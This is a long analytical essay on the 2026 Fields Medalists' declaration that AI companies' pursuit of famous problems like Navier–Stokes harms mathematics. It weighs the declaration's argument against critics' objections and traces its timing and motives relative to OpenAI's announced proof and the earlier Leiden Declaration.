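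The students, many of them undergraduates, replied that they had not meant to cause such a stir. They said they had wanted to keep young people enthusiastic about mathematics and hopeful at a confusing time, and they thanked their critics for the feedback. Young mathematicians will have to work with these tools whatever their professors think of the companies, and a competition that rewards understanding might be a reasonable place to learn. The students had a point here, and the letter did not fully answer it. But the companies paying for the competition had just been competing for publicity over the same sort of problem.

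### Celebration and mourning

The European Mathematical Society called the solution "a milestone in the history of mathematics" in the same statement that raised the problem of access. After listing its concerns about authorship and credit, the society joined "in admiration and celebration of this achievement." It praised both OpenAI's team and the mathematicians whose work had led to the proof.

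Baker described himself as angry, in mourning and excited all at once. He already used AI to prove theorems, write software and understand ideas that interested him, and he would have been delighted if the technology had stopped there. The solution of a Millennium problem felt to him like "an indescribable loss" when it should have felt like a triumph.

His first reason was that much of the news coverage, including the New York Times article, failed to mention Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. His second was that the proof had taken millions of dollars of computing on a model nobody else could use, and he thought OpenAI had spent the money only to get ahead of its commercial rivals. The first complaint is fair to the Times but not to Quanta Magazine or Scientific American, which both explained the two men's work. In the second, he overstates what anyone outside the company knows about its motives,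 although Axios and others had also pointed out the rivalry.

Baker also quoted his colleague Josephine Yu, who sees reading a paper as a way of being in conversation with the people who had the ideas. She compared AI-generated mathematics to an album of AI-generated songs from a favorite band, which other people might buy but she wouldn't. Someone who values mathematics mainly for its theorems will not feel the loss of that conversation. Yu's objection doesn't depend on how OpenAI behaved, so better citations or wider access to the model would not resolve it.

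That same week, a group of mathematicians that included many leading figures launched the Association for Human Mathematics. Howlett reports that they had been working on it since before the Navier–Stokes news. Naomi Sweeting, an assistant professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told him that people had felt "for a while now" that the relationship between mathematics and the AI companies was harmful and short-sighted. She wanted a future that was "good for humans and good for mathematics."

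## What the declaration argues, and the objections to it

The 25 medalists argue, in fewer than 1,000 words, that AI companies and mathematicians want different things from mathematical problems, and that the way the companies use these problems damages mathematics. They think AI could help people study and understand mathematics, and do not oppose it in itself, but they think the people who control the technology will largely decide whether it helps. Tao linked to a separate website where anyone could sign the text. Le Monde published a French version the same day.

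### Who signed

| Year of medal | First signatories |
|---|---|
| 1978 | Pierre Deligne |
| 1986 | Simon Donaldson |
| 1990 | Shigefumi Mori |
| 1994 | Pierre-Louis Lions, Efim Zelmanov |
| 1998 | Maxim Kontsevich, Curt McMullen |
| 2006 | Andrei Okounkov, Terence Tao, Wendelin Werner |
| 2010 | Elon Lindenstrauss, Ngô Bảo Châu, Stanislav Smirnov, Cédric Villani |
| 2014 | Artur Avila, Manjul Bhargava, Martin Hairer |
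| 2018 | Caucher Birkar, Alessio Figalli, Peter Scholze |
| 2022 | Hugo Duminil-Copin, June Huh, James Maynard, Maryna Viazovska |
| 2026 | Yu Deng |

Support was strongest among recent winners. Of the living mathematicians who accepted the medal between 2006 and 2022, only Akshay Venkatesh (2018) is missing from the list. Lions, Villani, Hairer, Figalli, Tao and Deng all work in or near partial differential equations, so the group included people qualified to judge OpenAI's proof.

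The declaration had more than 7,200 signatures by September 16, according to M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich who wrote one of the responses in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). The Leiden Declaration, a June statement on AI and mathematics, has about 4,440. People who sign such a text usually agree with its general direction, and most of the published objections concern particular claims.

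### From understanding to misalignment

The argument has six steps:

1. The primary goal of mathematics is "conceptual understanding and insight."
2. Mathematicians solve problems as a means to that goal.
3. Until recently, the solution of a famous problem was a sure sign of new insights and methods, which other mathematicians then spent years working through.
4. AI can now produce solutions without that process.
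5. AI companies use the problems as benchmarks, that is, as standard tests of what a model can do.
6. The goals of the companies and of mathematicians are therefore "severely misaligned," and the companies' push to solve problems harms mathematics.

The medalists apply the word "misaligned" to the companies. The term comes from AI research, where it describes a system that pursues something other than what people intended.

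They call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and the two words refer to different benefits. A problem is a tool because people learn by working on it, even if they fail. Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician who won the medal in 1998, did not sign, but he agrees with this point and illustrates it from his childhood. At about 11, writes Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that for $n > 2$ no positive whole numbers satisfy $x^n + y^n = z^n$. He began with cubes and looked at the differences between neighboring ones, then at the differences between those differences:

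- Cubes: 1, 8, 27, 64, 125
- First differences: 7, 19, 37, 61
- Second differences: 12, 18, 24
- Third differences: 6, 6

He noticed that $n$th powers always end in a constant row of $n!$, which for cubes is $3 \times 2 \times 1 = 6$. This didn't help him with Fermat. But when his teachers covered difference sequences and polynomials years later, he understood them much better than he would have otherwise.

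A problem is a proxy because solving it is evidence of understanding. As long as only people solved problems, nobody could settle a famous one without a new idea. Others then discussed the idea, gave talks on it and simplified it until a textbook could present it to students. Similarly, a good essay used to show a teacher that a student had thought about the subject. If a chatbot wrote the essay, the teacher can no longer conclude much from it.

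It follows fairly easily that the companies and the mathematicians have different goals, but this doesn't show that the companies do harm. People with different goals often help each other. A publisher who cares only about profit, for example, still gets books to readers. The medalists' case for harm rests on three further claims: that solutions produced in bulk could ruin good areas of research, that companies announce results too hastily to explain them or credit earlier work, and that mathematicians will stop passing ideas on to one another. Some of these claims can be tested against the Navier–Stokes release.

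### Problem-solvers and theorists

The view that mathematics aims at understanding was already common. Peter Scholze, one of the signatories, said that "the goal of mathematical research is human understanding" when he endorsed the Leiden Declaration (quoted in IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*). In August, *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) described human understanding as the product of mathematical work, and theorems and proofs as its residue.

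One reason to think that proving theorems can't be the whole goal is that a computer could produce endless theorems and open problems that nobody would want to read. As Litt (2026) points out in *A beginning for mathematics*, it could start from the standard axioms and apply the rules of inference forever, with no attention to what the results mean. It could also produce unlimited open problems by listing every possible statement in alphabetical order.

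Daniel Litt, a professor at the University of Toronto, sees no consensus among mathematicians on a common goal, whether understanding or anything else. Some want to solve problems, some think of mathematics as play or poetry, and some believe they are exploring a realm that exists independently of us. Others mainly want to pass on a love of the subject.

The main reason Gowers gives for not signing is that he worries the declaration tells many mathematicians, himself included, that their mathematical temperament is wrong. He describes a spectrum from mathematicians who want above all to solve problems, and value understanding because it helps them do so, to those who want above all to understand, and value problems because they help with that. He thinks mathematics has benefited from having people all along this spectrum.

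Gowers's disagreement is friendly. He agrees that mathematics faces a crisis and fears that mathematicians will become bitterly divided over it, and Tao republished his essay on the blog that carries the declaration. Gowers also disclosed that OpenAI gives him free access to its best models, some of them a few days before release, but has never paid him. His research group in Cambridge was trying to get computers to prove theorems by studying how people do it, and AI's success has removed one of the main reasons for the group to exist.

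Jacob Tsimerman, one of the 2026 medalists, goes further. In a post on X addressed to Litt, he wrote that solving problems is almost all of mathematical research, as 凤凰网 reported in July. The post came well before the declaration, but Gowers describes his own attitude as very similar and notes that Tsimerman did not sign either. On the day he received the medal, Tsimerman announced that he would join OpenAI to work on AI safety. Spektrum's *Zukunft der Mathematik* reports that he faced harsh criticism for leaving research. The job justifies some caution about his opinions on AI companies, but gives little reason to doubt his description of how he works.

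The objection weakens the word "primary" more than the rest of the argument. Even a mathematician who only wanted to be first had to find a new idea and explain it well enough for others to accept the proof, so the mathematical community gained understanding whatever the solver's motive. Gowers suspects that most signatories care more about what mathematicians understand together than about what one person understands.

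The medalists leave out a loss that matters a great deal to people like Gowers and Tsimerman. Someone who loves solving problems loses something when a machine solves one first, even if it explains its proof perfectly.

### An answer and a solution

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, grants that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding. In Proofs and Prompts he objects that what counts as understanding keeps changing. Mathematicians once relied on geometric constructions, then on symbolic calculation, and later on numerical methods and computer-assisted proofs. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Mathematicians use the result anyway, as they use many theorems whose proofs they have never digested. Nguyen sees building on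 machine-checked proofs as a continuation of this practice. If it takes many mathematicians to interpret an AI system's proof, he suggests, that may even help them decide what is worth understanding.

He is right about how mathematicians work, but the classification is an awkward example for him. A group of mathematicians has spent decades writing a shorter version of its proof, partly because the people who understood the original were growing old.

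Nguyen also compares hard mathematical problems to finding a ship's longitude, once a great scientific challenge with a large reward. Satellites now do it, and nobody misses the difficulty. But a navigator only wants to know where the ship is, whereas hardly anyone needed the answer to the Navier–Stokes problem for a practical purpose. As Quanta Magazine explained, engineers can go on using the equations as before. Nearly all the theorem's value lies in what people can learn from it.

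In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) examined OpenAI's release using a related distinction between logical proofs, which a machine can check step by step, and intelligible proofs, which give people ideas they can grasp, explain to one another and use elsewhere. Mathematicians need both. William Thurston had a major insight about three-dimensional spaces, but critics complained that his incomplete proofs could block progress instead of inspiring it. People could in principle follow Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, but they found it very hard to check, so he set out to have a computer check it.

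OpenAI's Lean files are clearly a logical proof, but on September 12, De Toffoli and Duede were not yet convinced that the company had supplied an intelligible one. They therefore called the result an answer and denied that AI had really solved the problem. They quoted the Clay Mathematics Institute, which says that a proof gives "not only certitude, but also understanding."

That doubt was reasonable four days after the release, though somewhat harsh on OpenAI, whose paper opens with a readable account of the mechanism. The medalists' complaint about poor exposition fits the release fairly well, particularly where they say that companies leave no time to isolate new methods and ideas. OpenAI left much of that work to others, chiefly Lei and Ren.

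If De Toffoli and Duede are right about what "solution" means, people outside OpenAI turned the company's answer into one during the autumn. This describes what happened to the mathematics well, though it is an odd way to talk about who solved a problem. It also supports the medalists' claim that ideas conceived by AI need willing mathematicians to develop them.

AI systems may soon do much of this explaining themselves. Doğan asks why anyone should assume that they will become extremely good at proving theorems but stay weak at everything else. Litt takes the possibility seriously and imagines a machine that writes beautiful explanations, knows which questions interest us, and asks deeper ones of its own. He argues that even this machine would not by itself give people understanding. He expects an explosion of new mathematics and thinks human mathematicians will be needed more than ever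 if people value human understanding. Universities and governments would have to value it enough to pay for it, and Litt's gloomier forecast is that understanding will stall if academic institutions don't adapt.

### Fertile ground

The medalists' gravest warning is that producing "true/false" statements ever faster "could destroy fertile ground." They don't explain in any detail how this would happen.

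In the same post, Tsimerman uses his own field as an example. Much of it works on the Zilber–Pink conjecture, a very general statement in number theory. The André–Oort conjecture, on which he did his prize-winning work, is a special case. Professors, postdocs and graduate students break off other special cases, try out strategies and look for analogies. If someone proved the general conjecture, he wrote, his main research area would disappear and all of these people would have to find new problems. He described that search as disorienting, tiring and not always fun. In the past, only another mathematician could end a field this way, and it happened very rarely, but now an AI model could do it at any time.

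Sang-il Oum, who leads a discrete mathematics group at South Korea's Institute for Basic Science, describes a similar fear in *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다* (정, 2026). He worries that using AI on a huge batch of problems and solving a few of them could cut off the young shoots of mathematics and leave a wasteland. OpenAI's September campaign was of this kind. It attacked many problems at once, and the company announced solutions to two of them.

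The economist Gans (2026), in *The Mathematicians are struggling*, compares what mathematicians may lose with what library users largely lost when online search replaced browsing. Readers who went to the shelves for one book often found a better one next to it. Few would give up online search to get that back, so the comparison suggests that losing a side benefit is not enough to condemn a faster method. The medalists would answer that in mathematics the discoveries along the way are the main benefit.

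So far, research related to Navier–Stokes looks productive. In the three months after the announcement, mathematicians simplified the proof, showed where its method fails and applied the method of OpenAI's Euler proof to another equation. The version of the problem without a force is still open.

However, one famous theorem is a poor test of what happens when models mass-produce theorems. Specialists will drop other work to study a Millennium problem, but not to study the thousandth theorem that a model proves in a week. Three months is also too short to tell whether fewer young people will choose to work on fluids.

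### Haste and credit

The complaint that companies rush to announce results fits the Navier–Stokes release well. OpenAI published the proof three days after its agents found it. Mathematicians with a result this important often show it privately to a few experts first and revise it for weeks or months. Those experts would probably have noticed that the paper didn't cite Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

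Buckmaster and Alpöge also hurried, but their case still supports the medalists because they blamed outside pressure. Most of it came from a company that had entered the same area of research.

The computational biologist Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, finds it ironic that the medalists also hurried. Tao admitted it was unfortunate that they didn't have time to consult more widely, as the organizers of the Leiden Declaration did, but said the situation was too urgent to wait. The irony is mild, since a statement of opinion has no proof to explain and few earlier results to cite. But in a slower process, someone with Gowers's view might have persuaded the group to soften the sentence about the primary goal of mathematics.

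The complaint about credit applies only partly to this case. OpenAI had corrected its reference list and acknowledged Buckmaster and Alpöge's priority on the forced Euler equations before the declaration appeared. The medalists write that AI solutions raise "severe attribution and plagiarism questions," without accusing anyone. Nobody has shown that OpenAI copied anything, though the company could not rule out indirect influence through its training data.

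This uncertainty suggests that good intentions alone would not ensure proper credit. A mathematician who takes an idea from a paper usually remembers reading it and can cite it, but neither a model that has learned from much of the literature nor the company that trained it can reliably trace an idea to its source. OpenAI could add the missing references because specialists knew what they were. In a less famous area, the omission might go unnoticed.

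### Students

The medalists call students and ideas "the most precious resources of our profession." They write that mathematicians often suggest a problem to a student for the skills it will develop, and that this takes time and depends on human contact.

The Navier–Stokes release provides no evidence of harm to students. It overtook the work of established researchers. The closest example involving a student is Martínez-Zoroa, whose cascade method began as a dissertation. He is a good example of how a hard problem can help a young mathematician develop, but his career doesn't show that AI has since hurt anyone's training.

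Hyunwoo Kwon, a doctoral student in applied mathematics at Brown University, told 정 that the more immediate danger is to beginners, who need to get stuck on exercises and work their way to a new idea. He said chatbots are a powerful temptation and typically give students one answer to a problem that has several, so they don't learn to look at it from different sides. This harm is plausible, but it comes from ordinary chatbots, and students would face the same temptation if no company had ever tried to solve a Millennium problem.

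A race between companies could also hurt students by using up the problems that advisers would have given them. Advisers usually give students problems of moderate difficulty and rarely a Millennium problem, so the Navier–Stokes proof doesn't show whether AI is exhausting the supply of suitable problems. At a press conference described in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, Tsimerman advised young people to keep learning, because nobody knows how the world will turn out, and to engage with AI.

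Pachter objects to how the medalists describe their profession when they write that they nurture students and ideas "with great care." He cites the careers of mathematicians whose work contributed to the study of fluids and related equations. Juliusz Schauder, who developed an important tool with Leray, taught in a high school because antisemitism kept him out of university posts. When the Nazis threatened his life, he asked mathematicians abroad for help. Many declined, and the Germans murdered him. Olga Ladyzhenskaya was shortlisted for the Fields Medal in 1958, the year Pachter says she proved her theorem on two-dimensional flow. The committee passed her over, and no woman won until 2014. Karen Uhlenbeck, who later won the Abel Prize, heard early in her career that universities did not hire women.

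These cases are decades old, but Pachter adds more recent ones. About three years after he joined the mathematics department at Berkeley, where he worked for 18 years, it lost a government grant because it mentored students poorly. He also notes that only one of the 25 signatories is a woman.

Pachter's examples refute the medalists' sentence as a general description of the profession. They don't show that AI companies are harmless, and he doesn't claim that they are. He agrees that the companies and mathematicians have different goals, but argues that mathematicians have not acted according to their own stated goals, so aligning AI with the profession as it stands would be a mistake.

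The medalists extend their argument about training to other professions. Years of training have produced both the immediate work and people who can ask new questions. For example, a young lawyer who drafts contracts learns to see what might go wrong in them. If AI drafts them all, clients will still get their contracts, but fewer people will learn to judge whether they are any good. The declaration gives no evidence from another profession, so this part of it is a forecast, though it seems reasonable wherever beginners learn by doing the work that AI is taking over. Howlett reports that the Association for Human Mathematics also sees mathematics as a test case for the rest of society.

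### Companies, institutions and the technology itself

Doğan agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but the declaration left him "completely dissatisfied." He responds to the claim that companies have different goals with "Well, of course," since they are businesses and there was never any reason to expect them to share mathematicians' aims. He thinks complaining about this now makes the profession look naive, especially since Tao and other prominent mathematicians spent years encouraging colleagues to engage with AI.

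Doğan would rather the medalists had looked at how universities and journals reward people. Hiring committees judge young researchers by their publication lists, and departments count papers and citations. He argues that mathematicians built institutions that reward output, so they can hardly blame machines for becoming very efficient at producing it.

Isabelle Gallagher, the head of the French Mathematical Society, later made a similar confession for her profession in *Slow Maths* (Gallagher, 2026). She writes that mathematicians turned colleagues into heroes for their technical feats and gave ever larger prizes to a few people. They looked on, amused or even flattered, when a foundation offered dollar prizes for solving a short list of problems. The Millennium problems were thus a kind of benchmark for people long before AI companies used them to test models.

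The Fields Medal is part of the same culture. Tsimerman told Quanta Magazine (2026) that for years he had tried not to focus on winning it, but two years ago he knew he was close and let himself become obsessed. The signatories owe much of their authority to this prize. That doesn't make their argument wrong, but they say the profession must adapt "in several ways" without listing them. They were better placed than almost anyone to call for changes in how mathematicians give out jobs and honors.

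The declaration asks mathematicians, companies and society to deal with the issues urgently, but it proposes no specific rules for the companies either. It doesn't ask them to leave famous problems alone, to wait before publishing, to contact people already working on a problem, or to share their models. Han Woo Park, a dean at Yeungnam University, told 정 that the declaration requires researchers to disclose their use of automated tools and holds human authors responsible for the results. Neither requirement is in the text, and Park may have been thinking of the Leiden Declaration.

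The declaration's vagueness probably made it easier for 25 people to agree within days, and for thousands more to sign. It also means a company can't tell what it would have to do to satisfy the signatories.

Litt doubts that the companies' behavior is the main issue. AI systems can already produce fairly good results for a few dollars each, so he wants a plan that would work even if every laboratory behaved well. He thinks the technology itself will force mathematics to change, while the medalists put more weight on the decisions of the people who control it.

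The events of September partly support each side. Buckmaster and Alpöge proved their theorems mainly with tools that any customer could buy, and Oum complains about papers by people without mathematical training who used a chatbot to find a counterexample they don't understand. No promise from OpenAI would have prevented either. But the Navier–Stokes proof took millions of dollars and a model that only OpenAI could use. A few companies still decide which of the most famous problems get attacked, how fast, and who hears about it first. That control will weaken as strong models become cheaper, so the medalists' diagnosis looks better for now, but Litt's looks better in the long run.

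Others soon made the kind of concrete proposal that the medalists had not. A week after the declaration, Grant Sanderson, who makes the popular 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, suggested on Tao's blog that universities give academic credit for "motivated explanations," which are roughly explanations that make clear why anyone would think of each step. Sanderson (2026) writes in *If math is more than proof* that if proofs no longer show that somebody has understood something, mathematicians need to reward something else that does.

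In an essay written before this proposal, Litt warns against rewarding exposition, asking questions and building theories instead of proofs just because AI is still comparatively weak at them. Models improve much faster than universities change their rules. If a model can soon write a good motivated explanation, the explanation will stop being evidence of a person's understanding, just as the proof did. A conversation with the author would be harder to fake, and Litt wants to preserve learning seminars and students dropping in on professors to talk about mathematics.

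In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard for two days to draft recommendations. The organizers' report (Planet Musings, 2026) lists five working groups: evaluating and publishing research, coordinated action, open-source tools, formalization in systems such as Lean, and collaboration between universities and AI laboratories.

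## How far the announcement caused the declaration

Much of the press took the declaration for a protest against OpenAI. *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* (2026), a report by The Economist reprinted in Hindustan Times, includes a photograph of Tristan Buckmaster whose caption says that OpenAI "appears to have gazumped" him and Levent Alpöge. In British English, to gazump people is to outbid them for a house after the seller has accepted their offer. The headline of Caixin's *科技公司疑“截胡”人类成果 25位菲尔兹奖得主联名抗议* (2026) uses a mahjong term with a similar meaning, 截胡, for taking the tile that another player needed to win. In the introduction to *Appello delle medaglie Fields*, its Italian translation of the declaration, Maddmaths! says that the medalists wrote their letter because OpenAI's news about Navier–Stokes had aroused misgivings as well as great interest.

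Manach (2026), in *L’IA menace la pratique scientifique, déplorent des milliers de mathématiciens*, connected the declaration with a series of AI "resolutions" of mathematical problems. The declaration's wording supports this reading, since the medalists mention neither OpenAI nor Navier–Stokes and write about "the last few months," major problems "in many fields of mathematics," and "these solutions," in the plural.

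### When the medalists wrote it

Tao posted the declaration at 1:27 p.m. New York time on Friday, September 11, three days after OpenAI's announcement and three and a half days after Buckmaster's statement. This timing would be quite a coincidence if the declaration had nothing to do with either. If the medalists had been going to publish such a text anyway, with every day from June through December 2026 equally likely, the chance of its falling within the three days after the announcement would be 3 in 214, or 1.4 percent.

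But two events can be close in time without one causing the other. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) came out on June 2, the month after OpenAI announced that AI had solved a famous geometry problem. By then it had been in drafting for eight months. Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* opens with the shock that result caused, so a reader could easily conclude that the result led to the declaration. The three-day gap in September is strong evidence that the announcement caused the medalists' declaration only if they also wrote their text around that time.

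The medalists wrote the declaration quickly. Tao said it "grew out of discussions between ourselves over the last week," which doesn't establish whether the discussions began before the announcement. Taken literally, that week began on September 4, the day before OpenAI's agents found the proof and four days before anyone outside could read it. But Tao said this on a Friday, so he may have meant only since Monday.

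The end of the drafting is easier to date, and the text was probably close to final by Thursday, September 10. The Economist's report, as reprinted by the Hindustan Times, gives the number of medalists as 24, as Maddmaths! did at first, so journalists had probably seen the text before the 25th person signed. Tao announced the declaration on Mastodon 12 minutes after his blog post and linked to The Economist's article, which was already online. Le Monde published a French translation the same day.

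If the medalists began only after the announcement, they had about two days to write and agree on a text of fewer than 1,000 words. That is fast for two dozen people in different countries, but possible if most of them already held similar views.

Tao doesn't say who proposed the declaration or who wrote the first draft. If someone began before September 8, one likely prompt was the rumor that Anthropic had a Navier–Stokes proof, which reached millions of people on X that weekend. In that case the problem would still have set off the declaration, but through the rumor rather than OpenAI's announcement.

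This might also help explain why the medalists wrote about "AI companies" in general. But the facts of the dispute were unclear that week, which was another good reason to leave out names.

### Complaints older than the announcement

Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology recalled in Cursor's *Mathematicians warn about the dangers of AI in a declaration* that the idea for the Leiden Declaration came up in a pub during a conference in Cambridge. In September 2025 about 60 people, including mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists, met in Leiden to discuss how machines were changing mathematical research. Portegies then convened a working group of 16, which drafted the text and revised it after comments from other mathematicians. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist in the group, described the work to Scientific American as "a long, arduous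 process with a lot of lively discussion."

The group was worried about five things:

- AI systems produce proofs that look right but may be wrong.
- Models return other people's ideas without proper credit.
- Universities and funders may start to reward the use of AI for its own sake.
- Companies announce results in press releases and blog posts before mathematicians can evaluate them.
- Companies may come to influence which questions mathematicians study.

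The fourth complaint was already familiar. Portegies gave Scientific American the example of AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system. The company announced in 2024 that AlphaProof had solved three difficult competition problems, but a peer-reviewed journal published the methods more than a year later.

Unlike the medalists, the Leiden group made detailed requests. It asked mathematicians to disclose the tools they use in every paper, to look actively for the sources of an AI system's ideas, and to take full responsibility for correctness. It asked mathematical societies to insist on peer-reviewed publication and to prepare "to become involved if major mathematical results are claimed using unconventional means." It asked governments to regulate the AI industry and pay for public computing, and asked companies that work with mathematicians to follow at least the standards mathematicians expect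 of their colleagues.

The International Mathematical Union and Peter Scholze endorsed the earlier declaration. Scholze told IMA that it was "coming at the right time," so he was publicly worried three months before OpenAI's announcement. The Next Web's *The world’s mathematicians just issued a formal declaration* lists him among the signatories of the September declaration. Gowers signed neither declaration and answered both in blog posts.

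Nearly everything in the medalists' text has a counterpart in the earlier one.

| The medalists, September 11 | The Leiden group, June 2 |
|---|---|
| Companies use mathematical problems as benchmarks | Companies misleadingly use mathematical tasks to measure their products' general reasoning |
| Companies announce solutions in a rush | Companies seek publicity "on market timelines," ahead of proper evaluation |
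| AI solutions raise questions of credit and plagiarism | Models often fail to cite the human work they draw on |
| Mass-produced answers could destroy fertile ground | Automation could permanently cost the field some of its understanding |
| Students need time and human contact to develop | The threats often fall hardest on students and early-career mathematicians |
| Other professions face similar problems | Other researchers and creative professions face similar challenges |

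The medalists' complaints therefore did not come from the announcement, but the medalists considered AI far more capable than the Leiden group had. In June, the Leiden group put unreliable proofs first on its list of threats and advised governments not to "believe the hype," because companies have a commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do. The medalists began their September declaration by granting that AI can solve major open problems. They feared that it would flood mathematics with correct answers, and never complained about wrong proofs.

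The summer's results explain much of this change. The geometry problem that OpenAI's model settled in May was the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs among $n$ points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid of 100 points with unit spacing has 180 such pairs, a little under $2n$, and other arrangements have more. The model disproved Erdős's conjecture that the maximum can grow only slightly faster than $n$, more slowly than $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$.

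In July Alpöge announced that Anthropic's model had settled the Jacobian conjecture. At the start of August, *L'IA d'OpenAI résout 10 problèmes mathématiques de haut niveau* (Lausson, 2026) reported that an internal version of OpenAI's Astra model had solved ten major open problems. The article already included the worry, later expressed by the medalists, that AI was producing proofs faster than people could understand them. Anthropic also made progress in August on the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, according to a September 2026 update of *Navier-Stokes, conjecture de Poincaré* (Lesage and Lausson, 2019).

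The medalists' phrase about "mass production" fits the August results better than the Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI announced two theorems on September 8, and the one that made the news answered one old question. Someone who had followed only that story would probably not have described the problem as one of quantity.

Mathematicians also had a chance to compare their worries in July at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia, where Portegies planned to speak about the Leiden Declaration. *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (Hairer, 2026) explains why Martin Hairer, one of the 25 signatories of the medalists' declaration, joined a group that advises AI companies on mathematics. In it, he recalls many "intense but thoughtful and respectful discussions" at his own institution and at gatherings such as the congress. Such discussions would help explain how the medalists could agree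 on a text within days. Nothing suggests that anyone proposed a letter at the congress, though, and Tao dates the discussions that produced it to September.

### Tao's warning of September 3

On September 3, five days before the announcement, Tao made the medalists' central argument in a Mastodon thread, using Navier–Stokes as his example of how an AI solution could hold a field back.

He wrote that, until recently, the problem had seemed likely to become a success story for AI-assisted mathematics, with people using AI tools both to solve it and to prepare the next round of progress. He now thought it increasingly realistic that a solution produced mainly by AI would take a form that spoiled the problem as a source of further advances. He made the same point about the Euler equations. Both problems were still open at the time, as far as the public knew.

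Tao also noted that the problem matters little for practical uses of the equations. A solution would therefore be worth little if it gave people few ideas to build on.

Eight days later the medalists wrote that mass-produced answers could "destroy fertile ground." They also called famous problems "landmarks and lighthouses." Tao had used the lighthouse image in the New York Times report on OpenAI's proof, so his thinking probably influenced the declaration, whether or not he drafted it.

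The thread is good evidence that at least one signatory, Tao, had reached the argument before the announcement. It is weaker evidence that he reached it independently of the September events, because OpenAI's researchers had heard the rumor that two Millennium problems had been solved by September 1, and Tao may have heard something similar. Even so, he was worried about what such a solution would do to the field before he could have seen how OpenAI would present one.

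### What signatories gave as their reasons

丁 and 舒 (2026) interviewed three signatories for *数学界的游戏规则被彻底改变了*, an article in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily. They asked each why he had signed and why he thought the declaration had to come out when it did. Two pointed to Navier–Stokes, but for different reasons.

Cédric Villani said that OpenAI's paper was the most direct reason for the declaration. He compared it with Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which Perelman worked on alone for seven years and others took four more to check. He said OpenAI's result had left mathematicians collectively dejected, with no joy at the efficiency. In early September, he had described the mood as that of an "end of history," according to Gastineau (2026) in *Maths et IA*.

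Villani said that speed was only part of the problem. Young mathematicians have traditionally earned jobs and respect by solving open problems, and he thinks this system collapses if a commercial program can solve them. His concern is about the solution itself, so he would presumably have had it even if OpenAI had cited everyone properly and nobody else had been working on the equations.

James Maynard said that the key trigger for him was the controversy around the announcement. He had become increasingly worried that the rapid rise of AI was pushing mathematics away from open, collaborative research, and the controversy made many of these worries concrete. His account suggests that the controversy prompted him to act on concerns he already had.

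In the interview, Maynard recounted the dispute evenly rather than with outrage, and suggested that both sides might now wish they had phrased some things differently. He was struck that OpenAI had heard a rumor about the pair's progress and quickly put enormous resources into the problem. He had also heard from colleagues who were now afraid to share some of their ideas openly. Tao's post linked to a short video interview with Maynard about the declaration, so Maynard was one of its early public representatives.

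June Huh thought the matter was urgent because AI had recently begun to make real progress on major open problems, so its effects were no longer hypothetical. He thought mathematicians should decide what they want to keep before new habits become the norm. He named no company or theorem, and he could have given nearly the same answer in August.

Huh and Maynard both use AI in their work. Huh asks several models the same question and compares their answers, and Maynard uses AI to check mathematics, write code and find references. They had seen the models improve and already knew before OpenAI's announcement that AI had become powerful. Villani doesn't use AI. He had been away from research for more than a decade, which may be part of why a single result influenced him so much.

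Hairer also wrote about a series of events, the results that AI companies had released over several months. He objected to the release of important results on "privately controlled websites" with "abject levels of scholarship" and little effort at presentation. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper was released on such a website, and its first version fits the complaint about scholarship because it didn't cite Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The complaint about presentation is harsher than that paper deserves, but Hairer was describing AI companies in general.

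These accounts come from only four people out of 25, and mathematicians who give interviews may not be typical of the group. 丁 and 舒 introduced their question about timing with a paragraph on OpenAI's announcement. If they did the same in the interviews, they may have prompted people to mention it, though Huh answered without doing so. People also tend to make their motives sound more coherent afterwards than they were.

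The signatories' own accounts are better evidence than the headlines for why they acted that particular week, and those accounts fit the timing. Reporters asked three of them directly. Two named the announcement or the controversy around it, and none described a plan that was already under way before September.

### Why Navier–Stokes and not an earlier result

According to Villani, the declaration was the first time Fields Medalists had spoken out together on an issue. The unit distance result had shocked many mathematicians in May, and ten solutions had arrived together in August, but neither had led to such a letter, so something about Navier–Stokes was different.

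The speed was impressive but not new, since mathematicians had already seen several long-standing problems solved within one summer. Villani mentioned the speed mainly to contrast it with Perelman's proof, and most mathematicians probably cared less about the "88 hours" than about what OpenAI's agents had solved.

Publicity alone doesn't explain much of the declaration either. The medalists wrote that AI's successes had been making headlines outside mathematical circles "in recent months," so they had seen the earlier coverage. Navier–Stokes got more attention mainly because it was a Millennium problem.

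The fame of the problem explains more. The medalists argued that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, and that argument becomes urgent when a machine solves one of the most famous problems. A result in combinatorics can shock specialists while colleagues in other fields hardly notice it, but every mathematician knows the Millennium list. The signatories work in many fields, and most had no professional stake in fluids.

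A later case supports this explanation. Gastineau reports that after Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, the Association for Human Mathematics responded that the proof built on more than a century of human work but did not advance mathematical understanding by a single day. This objection did not concern how a company had treated anyone. Solving a problem this famous was enough to bring an organized protest, though by then mathematicians had an organization ready to make one.

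The other new element was the treatment of Buckmaster and Alpöge. It tied general worries about credit and secrecy to two named people, and Maynard said the controversy was what prompted him. But it was probably not the main concern of the whole group, since the declaration has only two sentences on credit and plagiarism.

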